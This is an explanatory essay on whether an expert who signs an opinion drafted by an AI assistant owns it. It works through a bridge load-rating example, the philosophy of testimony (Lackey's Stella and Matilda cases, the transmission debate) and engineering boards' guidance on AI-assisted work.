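# When a human expert still owns an opinion shaped by an AI assistant

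## What it means to own an opinion

An expert opinion is a conclusion that someone with special training gives to people who have to act on it but lack that training. Doctors, engineers, accountants and scientists give such opinions every day, usually in writing and with a signature. AI assistants can now draft both the conclusion and the reasons for it, so the expert receives something that already looks finished. When she signs it, she may be stating her own belief or only passing on what the assistant produced. Philosophers have long studied parts of this problem in their work on testimony, assertion, belief and understanding, mostly with human sources in mind.

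### An engineer and a bridge

A haulage company wants to send an unusually heavy truck over an old steel road bridge, and the road authority asks a structural engineer whether the bridge can carry it. Engineers routinely answer such requests with a load rating, which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines as an analysis of how much traffic a bridge can safely carry, based on its plans and on what inspectors find. Another provision says that a bridge needs a new rating when its loads change, and that special permit loads need an analysis for each bridge they cross. Some ratings also need a sign-off, a human's formal approval before anyone uses the work. When engineers assign a rating from the original design, the Federal Highway Administration wants the person in overall charge of load rating, or a qualified delegate, to approve it.

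The engineer's letter contains a short calculation (the figures are invented). The most heavily stressed girder can resist a bending effect of 5,000 units, after safety factors. The bridge's own weight uses up 3,000 of them, and the truck would demand 1,600. Dividing what is left over by what the truck demands gives

(5,000 − 3,000) / 1,600 = 1.25

and anything above 1 means that the girder is strong enough. The letter ends: "In my opinion the bridge can carry the proposed load." It could have come about in four ways.

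- She studied the plans, did the calculation and reached her view before she opened the assistant, which only polished her text.
- The assistant drafted the letter from the plans, and she redid the calculation herself before signing.
- The assistant drafted the letter, and she read it through, found it plausible and signed.
- The assistant drafted the letter, and she skimmed it and signed.

The letter's wording is identical and its answer is correct in all four versions, so the road authority cannot tell from the letter which of these engineers it has hired.

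Professional bodies already face such cases. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considers an engineer who has AI software draft a groundwater report and then design plans for the same client. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. The board held that the report had stayed under the engineer's "direction and control", though it faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the plans, the profession's term for active engagement in the work from start to finish. The board could consider visible errors, but the bridge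 letter has none, so any difference between the four engineers must lie in how each relates to what she signed.

### Testimony, assertion and relay

Testimony, in the plain sense that the cases require, is telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, in or out of court, in a way that invites them to believe it. Philosophers define testimony differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* covers the main proposals. C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if it is evidence for what the speaker claims and the speaker has the competence or credentials to speak truly on the matter. Critics such as Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey object that a wildly unreliable speaker still testifies, though badly. The definition used here follows the critics, so a letter about the bridge from someone unqualified would also be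 testimony. The idea of invitation comes from Edward Hinchman, who holds that telling people something means inviting them to trust you that it is true.

To assert a claim is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. Most philosophers think that testifying requires asserting, but they disagree about whether every assertion is also testimony. That asserting makes someone answerable is itself a theoretical claim. Some rival accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* treat a rule as essential instead, such as that one should assert only what one knows. But the idea that an asserter commits herself to the truth of what she asserts, which Marsili calls influential in *The definition of assertion*, is the useful one for signed opinions because it specifies what the signer owes after signing. In John MacFarlane's version, which is the most exact, someone whose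 claim is appropriately challenged must give adequate grounds for it, pass the challenge to another asserter on whose testimony she relied, or withdraw the claim.

A relay is a statement that reports what a source said without the speaker vouching for it from their own judgement. For example, an engineer who writes "The assistant calculates that the bridge can carry the load" is asserting only what the assistant's output was, so her sentence is still true if the bridge buckles.

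MacFarlane's option of passing a challenge on to someone else is a borderline case of owning an opinion. An engineer who writes "the bridge is sound; ask my colleague for the figures" has still asserted that the bridge is sound, and the arrangement works because the colleague can answer the challenge. It is much less clear that an AI assistant can. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) leaves open how to distinguish mere influence from giving reasons when AI systems shape people's beliefs without taking part in the practice of offering reasons and answering for them.

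Every version of the bridge letter is worded as an assertion, because "in my opinion" presents the opinion as the engineer's own. It is harder to decide whether the engineer who skimmed did more than relay an opinion in the form of an assertion.

### Why anyone asks an expert

The road authority could run the assistant itself. It pays an engineer because it wants her judgement behind the answer as well as the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony illustrates the difference with a plant that someone tells you is poison oak. The speaker is either a neighbour who knows a little botany or a botanist with a doctorate who studies that species. You can come to know what the plant is from either of them, but your belief seems better off if it comes from the botanist. Linda Zagzebski explains this by saying that an authority's word replaces your other reasons on the question.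 Lackey and Katherine Dormandy think it is a very strong reason that you should add to the others. On both accounts, the extra weight comes from the expert's command of the subject.

Suppose the bridge authority had already put the plans through the same assistant and got the same 1.25. A letter from the engineer who recalculated would give the authority a second check, because she could have caught a mistake by the assistant, but a letter from the engineer who skimmed would only repeat the first result with a signature. Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer loses when the speaker lacks knowledge. On the transmission view, you can know something from testimony only if the speaker knew it, while on the generation view, testimony can give you knowledge that the speaker did not have.

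### Five conditions

As a working definition, owning an opinion requires belief, basis, grasp, openness to rejection and answerability. These conditions come from several literatures, and no single author proposes the whole list. The later cases will test whether an owner needs all five. Nobody has settled the question, and Guingrich and colleagues put the "minimal ownership condition for belief" first among their questions for philosophers.

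Belief means that the expert takes the conclusion to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes it in the usual way, as a kind of saying "yes" to a proposition. The engineer fails this condition if she thinks only about getting the letter out by five o'clock and signs with no view about the bridge. The condition is easy to meet, and even the engineer who skimmed may meet it if she trusts the assistant enough to drive across behind the truck.

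Basis concerns why the engineer holds her opinion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief's basis is the reason for which a person holds it, as opposed to other good reasons she has but does not base it on. The engineer does not meet this condition if she believes the bridge is sound because the assistant is usually right, but her letter gives the girder's strength as the reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the one a belief is based on, but the difference is easy enough to recognise in practice. Guingrich and colleagues similarly distinguish delegating an inquiry ("research this; I'll decide") from offloading the belief itself, as when someone endorses a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it.

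Grasp is the ability to explain the reasoning in one's own words, answer questions on it and apply it to a changed case. Suppose the authority mentions that it will resurface the bridge before the truck crosses, and that the new asphalt will use up another 500 units of the girder's strength. The sum becomes 1,500 / 1,600, about 0.94, and the answer changes from yes to no. The engineer lacks grasp if she cannot work this out without going back to the assistant. Strevens argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just having one. Alison Hills makes the related point that a person can accept on someone's say-so that one thing holds because of another, with only a dim sense of how the two connect. Such a person lacks the ability to draw further conclusions from the connection.

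People also easily misjudge their own grasp of something. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often wrongly think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedalling drives a bicycle. The engineer who read the draft and found it plausible might sincerely report that she had followed it, and be wrong. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to put one's reasons into words, while Stephen Grimm thinks people can understand something without being able to articulate it. The working condition requires experts to explain their reasons, since clients ask them questions. This may be hard on the veteran who can see that a girder is in trouble but struggles to say how.

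An opinion is open to rejection if the expert would have refused or changed the draft had it contained a mistake that an expert should notice. Suppose the inspection file had recorded rust that cut the girder's strength by 15 per cent, and the draft had ignored it. The true figure would then be 1,250 / 1,600, or 0.78. The engineer fails this condition if she would have signed that draft just as readily. Lackey gives the example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin tells him. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but would have done so despite massive evidence that Kevin was joking or lying. According to the argument, Quinn therefore doesn't know that Kevin is moving, although Kevin does. Like Quinn, the engineer is judged by what she would have done in a situation that didn't arise. This makes the condition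 hard to check, because a correct letter gives her nothing to reject. An outsider would need to know how she treats drafts that contain mistakes.

An expert is answerable for a claim if she defends it when challenged and accepts blame if it turns out to be wrong. The engineer does not meet this condition if, when the authority asks how she knows, she replies that the figure came from the software and that she cannot comment on it. The condition comes from the theory of assertion. C. S. Peirce held that a person who asserts something exposes herself to legal or moral penalties if it is false and she has no sufficient excuse. William Alston held that she knowingly lays herself open to blame.

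Engineering regulators have arrived independently at something close to three of the five. Under the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, an engineer who uses AI must be capable of reproducing its output without it and of answering questions about the engineering decisions. She should also exercise the authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and at the end, and accept full responsibility for it. Belief and basis have no counterpart there, perhaps because a board can examine records and put questions to a licensee but has no way to inspect why she believes something. (Having the authority to reject a draft is also a weaker thing than being disposed to use it.)

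The conditions may overlap. An engineer who understands a calculation will usually catch mistakes in it, but only if she reads the draft. Answerability might be a consequence of owning an opinion rather than part of what it means to own one.

### Typing, feeling and liability

Ownership in this sense does not depend on who typed the words. The engineer who redid the calculation owns the opinion in the letter, even though the assistant drafted it and the engineer may have typed very little. A secretary who typed the whole letter would not own the opinion, because the secretary would have no opinion about the bridge.

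Feeling that a text is one's own is a separate matter. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah et al., 2026), a small survey weighted towards heavy users of AI, found that people tended to disown work they had only approved, but could feel strong ownership of work they could not have done without AI. Such feelings are evidence about the person who has them, and an engineer could feel that the letter was entirely hers while being unable to say what happens when the asphalt goes on.

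Legal liability is the easiest of the three to mistake for ownership, because it resembles answerability. A rule can make an engineer liable for an opinion she signs, however she formed it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells licensees to keep complete responsibility for their work "regardless of the degree of AI assistance", so under its guidelines all four bridge engineers have the same responsibility. To be answerable, an engineer must also be willing to stand behind the letter and able to defend it. If she disowned it the next morning, she would still be responsible for it under the board's rule.

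## The teacher who does not believe what she teaches

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, devised a case in which a speaker seems to pass on knowledge that she does not have. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, is a devout Christian who has believed since early childhood that creationism is true and evolutionary theory false. She acknowledges that the scientific evidence against her belief is overwhelming and that she holds it on faith. But she does not think she should impose her religion on other people, least of all her pupils, and she sees it as her duty to teach whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable sources in the library, writes reliable lecture notes and tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She keeps her own view to herself, and the pupils believe what she tells them.

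After the lesson the pupils seem to know this fact, just as they would if their teacher accepted evolution. But Stella does not know it, because nobody can know something without believing it. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, add that she does more than repeat the library books, since she explains the claim and endorses it as an expert would.

The case does not depend on religion. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, collect many similar cases, including one of Lackey's that is closer to professional advice. A doctor understands that all the scientific evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism. Then his child is diagnosed with autism shortly after her vaccinations, and in his grief he stops believing that there is no link. When a patient asks him about it, he still correctly tells her that there is none, because he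 thinks he has a duty to say what the evidence best supports.

### The transmission view

Anyone who holds the transmission view has to deny that Stella's pupils know, or else explain how they know in spite of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the view into two claims:

- **Necessity.** A hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too.
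- **Sufficiency.** If the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes it on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated reason for doubt, then the hearer comes to know it.

Graham and Bachman compare the speaker to a friend who offers to pay your bar tab, which helps only if the friend has money. Defenders of the view also appeal to memory. You cannot know something today by remembering it unless you knew it earlier, and they think you likewise cannot know something by taking a speaker's word for it unless the speaker knows it.

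Tyler Burge and Robert Audi have defended both claims. Audi states necessity without qualification, but says only that a speaker's knowledge is "at least normally" enough for the hearer's. He also treats justification differently from knowledge: he thinks testimony can give a hearer a justified belief that the speaker's own justification does not explain, though it can only hand on knowledge. Elizabeth Fricker defended a version of sufficiency in 1987 and later became perhaps the best-known defender of necessity. She argues that to take someone's word for something is, in part, to believe that they know it. If they do not know it, the hearer's belief depends on a falsehood and so cannot be knowledge. Graham and Bachman reply that people do sometimes gain knowledge by way of a false belief. (An accountant who miscounts 41 invoices as 42 still knows that there are fewer than a hundred.)

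Stella's case challenges necessity. Sufficiency has problems too, and one of them matters for signatures. In another of Lackey's cases, Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while boating. She did see one, she is very reliable about whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business, and she would have told him the same thing even if she had seen nothing. Lackey concludes that Phil does not learn that there was an orca, although Jill knows it.

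An engineer can be in Jill's position. Suppose she knows from her calculation that the bridge will carry the truck, but would have signed the letter whatever the result, to keep the haulage company as a client. The road authority would have received the same letter even if the bridge had been too weak. Openness to rejection is one of the five conditions for owning an opinion, and its absence here also harms the reader.

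### Learning from words

Lackey herself holds a generation view. In *on testimony*, an interview with Marshall, she sums it up as the view that hearers learn from the speaker's words, not from the knowledge in the speaker's head. She asks whether the speaker's statement is reliable, meaning roughly that the speaker would make it only if it were true. Stella's statement passes because she says what the evidence supports and doesn't pass her private disbelief on to the class.

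On Lackey's account, the words must be reliable and the hearer must also have some positive reason to accept them. Lackey imagines someone who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. The diary opens with the claim that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. The claim is true and the diary is reliable, but the finder has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or use "not" to mean what we do. Lackey thinks it would therefore be irrational for the finder to believe the claim.

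Peter Graham also holds that testimony can generate knowledge, but he thinks this depends on whether the hearer's understanding of what the speaker has said is a reliable guide to the facts. His example is Alan, who lives in Malibu and whose colour experience and colour words are both inverted. The sky looks yellow to Alan, and he calls it "blue", by which he means yellow. His friend Eddie in Chicago takes him to mean that the sky is blue, believes it, and is right for as long as Alan's two inversions cancel out. Graham counts this as testimonial knowledge, but Lackey would not, because Alan never asserted that the sky was blue. Carter and Nickel point out that on Graham's approach even wind in the trees could inform a listener, if it sounded like a sentence only when that sentence was true.

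In his review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) accepts that Stella's pupils learn from her but rejects the conclusion that a speaker's words matter more than her state of mind. He argues that if the pupils found out why their teacher did not believe the lesson, some would be curious about how she resists the evidence and might come to share her outlook. If so, some of their confidence in the lesson had depended on assuming that she believed it. He adds that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so sensible listeners are right to reject statements that do not reflect the speaker's own view. His numbers are a guess, but the argument is a good one about ordinary readers. A road authority that discovered its engineer had no view about the bridge would trust her letter less, even if the letter was reliable.

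### Somebody earlier in the chain

The main reply to Lackey is that Stella's pupils do get their knowledge from someone who knows, though not from Stella. The biologists behind her library books know that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, distinguishes two senses of "source". Stella is the source of the children's belief, but that belief is knowledge because her words connect it to somebody who knows. Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, agrees that Lackey's case does not refute the orthodox view, although he wants to refute that view himself.

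This reply weakens the necessity claim. The last speaker no longer has to know, but somebody at the start of the chain must have known without relying on testimony. To refute the weaker claim, a critic needs a chain in which nobody knows.

Graham's example is a creationist teacher, Mr. Jones, who has acquired a sophisticated understanding of fossils in order to do his job properly. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly identifies it, and tells the children that this extinct creature lived there millions of years ago. He does not believe this, partly because he does not think the earth is that old. Nobody else has seen the fossil, so if the children know what he told them, they are the first people to know it.

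Carter and Nickel worry that Mr. Jones is not a practising scientist and does not follow valid scientific methods. They first replace him with Bella, a creationist post-doctoral researcher who finds remarkable fossils and writes a report saying that by scientific standards they prove human descent from *Homo erectus*. She shows it only to Stella, who teaches the claim. This version faces three objections. First, Stella could have learned the same thing from any introductory science book, so the claim still comes from someone who knows it. Second, Audi argues that if the pupils rely on Stella's word alone, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school only lets its teachers teach truths, they know, but not purely from testimony. Third, Sebastian Kletzl compares Stella to a lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides*,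 who says some things in the form "Parmenides holds that" and others outright, but is reporting the dialogue throughout. On this reading, Stella is telling the class what the experts say, and she knows what they say.

They designed their final case to avoid all three. A theory in physics predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and observing it would be compelling evidence against a certain religious doctrine. Three excellent physicists accept the doctrine, and a religious foundation funds their laboratories generously and without conditions. Each expects to show that the particle does not appear. One of them observes it and submits the finding to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment, confirm the result and recommend publication. None of the three physicists believes the result. Stella, who now teaches an elective high school physics class,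 chooses to present it to her pupils.

No textbook contains the discovery, so Stella has no other source for it. She was free to choose a different topic, which removes Audi's reason for calling her testimony unsafe. Carter and Nickel also argue that Audi's dilemma would disqualify nearly everything anyone learns in a classroom. Against Kletzl, they say that pupils in a science lesson take a plain statement as a claim about the world, and that Stella knows this and adds no qualification. Even if she is only reporting, they say, it is doubtful that she knows that the particle exists "according to" the physicist, since he does not believe in it. That answer is less convincing, because what a published paper reports does not depend on what its author privately thinks.

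Burge no longer thinks that some individual in the chain must know. He now says that in such cases the knowledge belongs to the chain collectively, as with a long proof that no single mathematician has full command of. Carter and Nickel suspect this is dogmatic, and question why the knowledge must have been somewhere before it reached the hearer. Stephen Wright offers a more modest fallback, that the speaker needs only to have good reasons for the claim and to speak on the basis of them, whether or not she believes it.

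Wright's version fits these cases well. The physicists, Mr. Jones and Stella all have the evidence but lack the belief. So the examples count strongly against requiring a believer somewhere in the chain, but much less against requiring that somebody has done sound work before a hearer can learn from the result.

### Hearsay

A defender of transmission can also deny that the awkward cases involve testimony at all. Carter and Nickel illustrate this with Rupert, who has laryngitis and a faulty router. He writes down questions for his eight-year-old son Ian to ask the internet provider over the phone. Ian repeats the answers to his father without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the connection. Rupert has learned what to do from a boy who did not know it. But Ian was working more like an answering machine than a witness. He passed on someone else's words without taking any view of whether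 they were reliable, and that is what Carter and Nickel call hearsay. In genuine testimony, as they describe it, the speaker understands the claim and knowingly offers it for the hearer to adopt. (Lawyers use "hearsay" for repeating what one heard another person say, which courts usually restrict as evidence, and some philosophers use it for testimony in general.)

Ian's hearsay is what this report calls a relay. The distinction marks a real difference between what Ian and Stella do, but it helps the transmission view only in Ian's case. Stella understands the claim and puts it forward in her own voice, so calling her lesson hearsay would require something like Kletzl's argument that she is secretly quoting.

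Some defenders go further and define "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that a speaker has transmitted, so whatever Stella's pupils gain must be knowledge of another kind. This makes the necessity claim true by definition. Graham and Bachman report that Lackey responds by asking why anyone should sort the pupils' knowledge into two kinds if a single account can explain both.

Audi, Fricker and Wright make a more substantial version of the move. If a hearer treats what someone says as a sign, as a farmer might treat the behaviour of cattle as a sign of rain, the speaker's state of mind doesn't matter. Faulkner applies this to Bertha, another of Lackey's characters, who has two brain lesions. One makes her mistake each kind of animal for another, and the other makes her lie about what she thinks she saw, so regularly that the errors cancel out. She sees a deer, thinks it is a horse, and says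 "deer". Faulkner accepts that a listener could learn about deer from Bertha by treating her like a thermometer, but denies that this is learning from testimony in the sense that interests him.

The difficulty is that Stella's pupils are relying on her word, not reading her as they would a thermometer. Graham and Bachman set out the argument by imagining two pupils with exactly the same psychology. One listens to a teacher who knows the lesson, and the other to a teacher who does not believe it. If the first pupil is relying on her teacher's word, so is the second, because what the teacher believes does not change what is going on in the pupil's mind.

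So the distinction mostly relabels the case when we ask what a hearer can learn, since Rupert's router works whichever word we use. The distinction is more useful for describing speakers, because it separates someone who takes a view of a claim from someone who only passes it on. The engineer who skimmed the bridge letter wrote "in my opinion", as someone giving testimony would, but had done hardly more than Ian did.

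### An AI draft at the head of the chain

In her case the chain begins with an AI assistant. It drafts the letter from the plans, she skims and signs it, and the road authority reads that the bridge can carry the truck. Suppose the letter is right. The engineers who wrote the textbooks used in the assistant's training knew how to rate a girder, and inspectors knew the condition of the steel, but no human had worked out whether this bridge could carry this truck. The authority therefore can't be defended as easily as Stella's pupils, by pointing to an expert further back who knows. Its position is more like that of the children on the field trip, except that Mr. Jones put the pieces together himself and the engineer left that to software.

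What the authority can learn from the assistant's draft depends partly on whether the draft is testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that most definitions of testimony exclude it, because they require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and he presumes that present AI systems have no intentions. He grants that this is uncertain and that some philosophers disagree. Lackey's looser definition, as Zimmerman describes it, allows an act of communication to count as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it as intended to convey the claim, whatever the speaker intended. A chatbot's answer might qualify under this definition, provided that producing text is an act of communication.

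Ori Freiman, whose work Bell discusses, prefers a neighbouring category. He coined "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies a claim, that no human had a direct part in producing, and that strikes its audience much as human testimony does. He does not say that it is genuine testimony. Bell doubts that new definitions help much, and suggests treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers wherever the differences do not affect the question. To choose between two systems, for instance, one would compare their track records, biases and agreement with other sources, as one does with rival human experts. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible testifier of the ordinary sort.

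If the assistant does testify, a strict transmission theorist will say that the authority knows only if the engineer knows, and the engineer knows only if the assistant does. That would require the assistant to have beliefs. The version that looks to the whole chain doesn't require the engineer to know, but it still requires a knower at the start. On Lackey's view, the authority can learn that the bridge is sound if the signed statement is reliable and the authority has decent grounds for accepting it, so nobody has to settle what the assistant believes.

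Another reading treats the draft as the output of an instrument. Carter and Nickel mention scientific instruments that report their results in ordinary sentences, and say that users gain knowledge from them without anyone claiming that the instrument knows anything. Even defenders of transmission can accept this, since they already allow that people learn from signs. The user then needs reason to think that the instrument works for this kind of measurement. Getting a correct reading by luck is not enough. Alvin Goldman imagines a box of thermometers in which all but one are stuck at 98 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone who happens to pick the working one, and has a temperature of 98, reads the right figure but does not learn their temperature from it.

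Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, thinks that all generative AI fails a test of this sort. He calls it an unsafe source, one that could too easily have been wrong, and concludes that we can't gain knowledge by trusting it. If he is right, an unchecked draft can't give the authority knowledge, even when its figure is correct. But a single verdict on all generative AI is too coarse for the bridge case, because how easily a draft could have been wrong depends on the system, the task and the checks around it. A routine load rating from complete plans is a very different task from a summary of an obscure dispute.

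On the instrument reading, a road authority that receives a signed report is relying on an instrument without knowing it. It trusts the report because of engineers' training and licences, which are not evidence of a particular assistant's error rate. Fricker would say that the authority's belief depends on the false assumption that the engineer knows, and so is not knowledge. Lackey could reply that the authority has positive reasons and a reliable statement, and needs nothing more. The disagreement would largely disappear if the engineer explained in the letter where the figure came from.

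The remaining possibility is that the text is not testimony at all. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, takes this position. It argues that how a reader should respond to a text depends on the process that produced it, so even identical texts can call for different responses. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, can answer follow-up questions, and may later correct it. According to the essay, nothing behind a language model's text (as of 2025) does these things. The essay also argues against publishing such text. If it contains something surprising that you haven't investigated, you don't know that it is right. If you have investigated, you could write something better yourself, and if nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

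That last challenge suits essays better than load ratings, since an unsurprising answer about a bridge can be exactly what a client needs. The essay's sharpest claim is that the text would not be *your* testimony even if AI systems turned out to have minds. It allows that the objection weakens as a person changes the draft.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a related position from the ethics of responsibility. They argue that because nobody can hold a machine to account for what it produces, its "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On their account, without the signature on the bridge letter, the text would give the authority no justification for believing it. But a person can accept responsibility for a text without checking it, and the engineer who skimmed may have done so sincerely. Her acceptance gives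 the authority someone to blame, but it doesn't make the calculation more likely to be right.

On the essay's stricter view, nobody has written the skimmed letter, and the sensible response is to ask the engineer to explain it. The reader might still learn something from the letter, though. A talk listed by the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) called AI output "fake testimony", because it mimics an act of communication without being one, and then asked whether that difference in kind affects how information spreads. The same question should be asked of the essay. Most of what the essay finds lacking in machine text (a mind to question, a reputation to track) concerns the relation between reader and author, and a reader can form a well-founded true belief without any of it.

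### Readers who learn from signers who own nothing

In Bell's example, a student gives an essay question about the collapse of the Soviet Union to several language models, picks one of the answers and hands it in as her own. Her professor realizes that a model wrote the essay, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The student may not even have read the passage the professor learned from.

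The professor has at least noticed where the text came from. The road authority has not, which is why the theories disagree about its case. Suppose the assistant is very reliable at ratings of this kind. On Lackey's view, the authority can then learn from the skimmed letter that the bridge is sound, even if the engineer has no view about the bridge, no idea how the figure arose, and no disposition to catch a mistake. So a reader can gain knowledge from a signed report without this being any evidence that the signer owns the opinion in it. Similarly, a client who checks an expert's past letters and finds them all correct learns that the letters were accurate, but not whether the expert was thinking.

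A reader can also fail to gain knowledge from an opinion that its author owns. In one of Graham's cases, the army of a small country orders every reporter to announce the president's assassination, whether or not it happens. Only one reporter refuses, and he then witnesses a real assassination and reports it. A passer-by who picks up his newspaper, but could as easily have picked up any of the others, doesn't learn that the president is dead. Yet the reporter believes his story, has first-hand evidence for it, would not have written it if it were false, and stands behind it. If most engineers' letters came straight from a bad tool, a client could likewise fail to gain knowledge from a careful engineer's letter, at least if the client chose her at random.

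Stella is a harder case for the five conditions than the engineer who skimmed. She can explain why scientists accept human evolution, and she would presumably throw out a lecture note that got the evidence wrong. She could also defend the lesson to a parent with that evidence. But she does not believe that humans evolved, so she has no belief that could be based on the evidence. By the working definition, she does not own the opinion, although she does her job far more conscientiously than a teacher who believes in evolution and reads out a handout.

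Some people will think this counts against the definition. Lackey remarks in the interview with Marshall that a judge can accept, or hold as a professional view, that a defendant is innocent while privately believing the defendant guilty. Perhaps a professional opinion requires only that kind of acceptance. This is plausible for roles with their own rules of evidence, such as a judge's. It fits the bridge case less well, because the road authority wants to know whether the engineer thinks the truck will get across. Stella can truthfully tell her class that the evidence supports human evolution. If she wrote "in my opinion, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", she would still teach her pupils something true about their ancestors, but she would mislead them about what she believes.

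## The doctor who repeats a colleague's diagnosis

Stella understood her lesson but did not believe it. In later work, Lackey describes a specialist with the opposite problem, who believes a diagnosis but cannot say what supports it. Matilda has been an oncologist at a teaching hospital for fifteen years. Her patient Derek has intense abdominal pain, so she orders an ultrasound and an MRI. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student training in oncology, reviews them. When she and Matilda talk briefly before Derek's appointment, Nancy tells her the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer but doesn't describe the results or give reasons. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, and Nancy is a reliable source.

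In *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011), Lackey argues that Matilda knows Derek has cancer but still should not have flatly told him so. Her knowledge is second-hand because it comes only from someone else's word, and isolated because she knows almost nothing else about the matter. If Nancy had talked her through the scans, Matilda would have had what Lackey calls "second-hand expertise". If Matilda had looked at the scans herself, her knowledge would have been at least partly first-hand.

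Lackey objects to asserting something from isolated second-hand knowledge when the hearer has a right to expect more. She has no objection to the knowledge itself, which is how most people know last night's football scores. But Derek came to an oncologist, and Lackey thinks an oncologist should be able to explain her diagnosis, at least in part. In another of her cases, Josie, a philosophy professor, writes in a signed recommendation letter that a student "has very polished writing skills". She knows this from a trustworthy colleague, but has not yet seen a page of the student's work.

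### Assert only what you know

Lackey argues against one half of a popular idea about assertion. Under Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, one must assert something only if one knows it. Ordinary conversation offers some support for this. People challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out, a speaker who then says only "I think so" or "probably" seems to have replaced her claim with a weaker one. The norm would also explain why it sounds odd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", and why you shouldn't tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost before you hear the result, however long the odds.

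Williamson's rule makes knowledge necessary for proper assertion. Matilda meets that requirement, so her case challenges only the converse claim, that knowledge is sufficient. On this claim, if you know something, your grounds are good enough for you to assert it, though you might still have other reasons to keep quiet, such as tact. Benton explains in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* that people can accept the rule and reject the converse, because some conversations may call for certainty or for knowledge on particular grounds.

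The converse, that knowing something is enough to justify asserting it, matters a good deal for anyone who signs AI drafts. If it were true, a doctor who knew a diagnosis only from a reliable system's output could state it without qualification, and nobody could fault her grounds.

Lackey rejects the necessity half as well. She describes a grieving doctor who has stopped believing that vaccines have no link with autism but still tells a baby's parents that there is none. In Lackey's view, the doctor asserts this properly without knowing it. Benton sees a tension here, because Lackey lets an expert assert what she has evidence for but doesn't believe, yet doesn't let an expert assert what she knows from a fellow expert. The two verdicts are consistent if patients want a specialist to command the evidence and care less about her private conviction. Grasp would then matter more than belief among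 the five conditions for owning an opinion.

### Where the fault lies

Some philosophers, including Anderson (2020) in *Knowledge and Assertion* and Mona Simion, deny that Matilda knows. Simion thinks Matilda has too little evidence. This reply is most tempting in the original version, where Matilda relies on a student. Lackey later made Nancy "a very competent colleague in oncology", and the reply looks weak against that version because doctors routinely learn things from competent colleagues.

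Peter Milne accepts that Matilda knows and that she did something wrong, but thinks the wrong was a failure in her social role. Specialists are supposed to have their evidence to hand, just as they are supposed to turn up on time. Lackey answers that medicine has this expectation because a diagnosis without reasons is worth less to the patient. If the profession let specialists pass on a single colleague's word, patients would stop going to them for an expert verdict. Carter and Gordon (2011) side with Lackey in *Norms of Assertion*.

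Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, side with Milne and have better examples. They start with Lackey's case of Smith, a NASA manager who has neglected his duty to monitor the space shuttle. On the morning of a congressional hearing into the Challenger disaster, a co-worker tells him that a failed O-ring seal caused it, and Smith repeats this to the committee as its expert witness. Bird and Hills then imagine Jones, who is advising a committee on a reactor design that uses O-rings. Asked for an example of a failure, she cites Challenger, which her close colleagues have studied but she has not. Smith and Jones assert the same thing on the same sort of basis, but only Smith seems to have cheated anyone, because the committee invited him to answer that very question. What an expert owes her audience therefore depends on the arrangement between them. Bird and Hills wonder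 whether using a national health service explains why they don't share Lackey's intuition about Matilda. They suggest that a patient who pays a specialist privately expects her to do the work herself, while a patient of a public service mostly wants the service to get it right.

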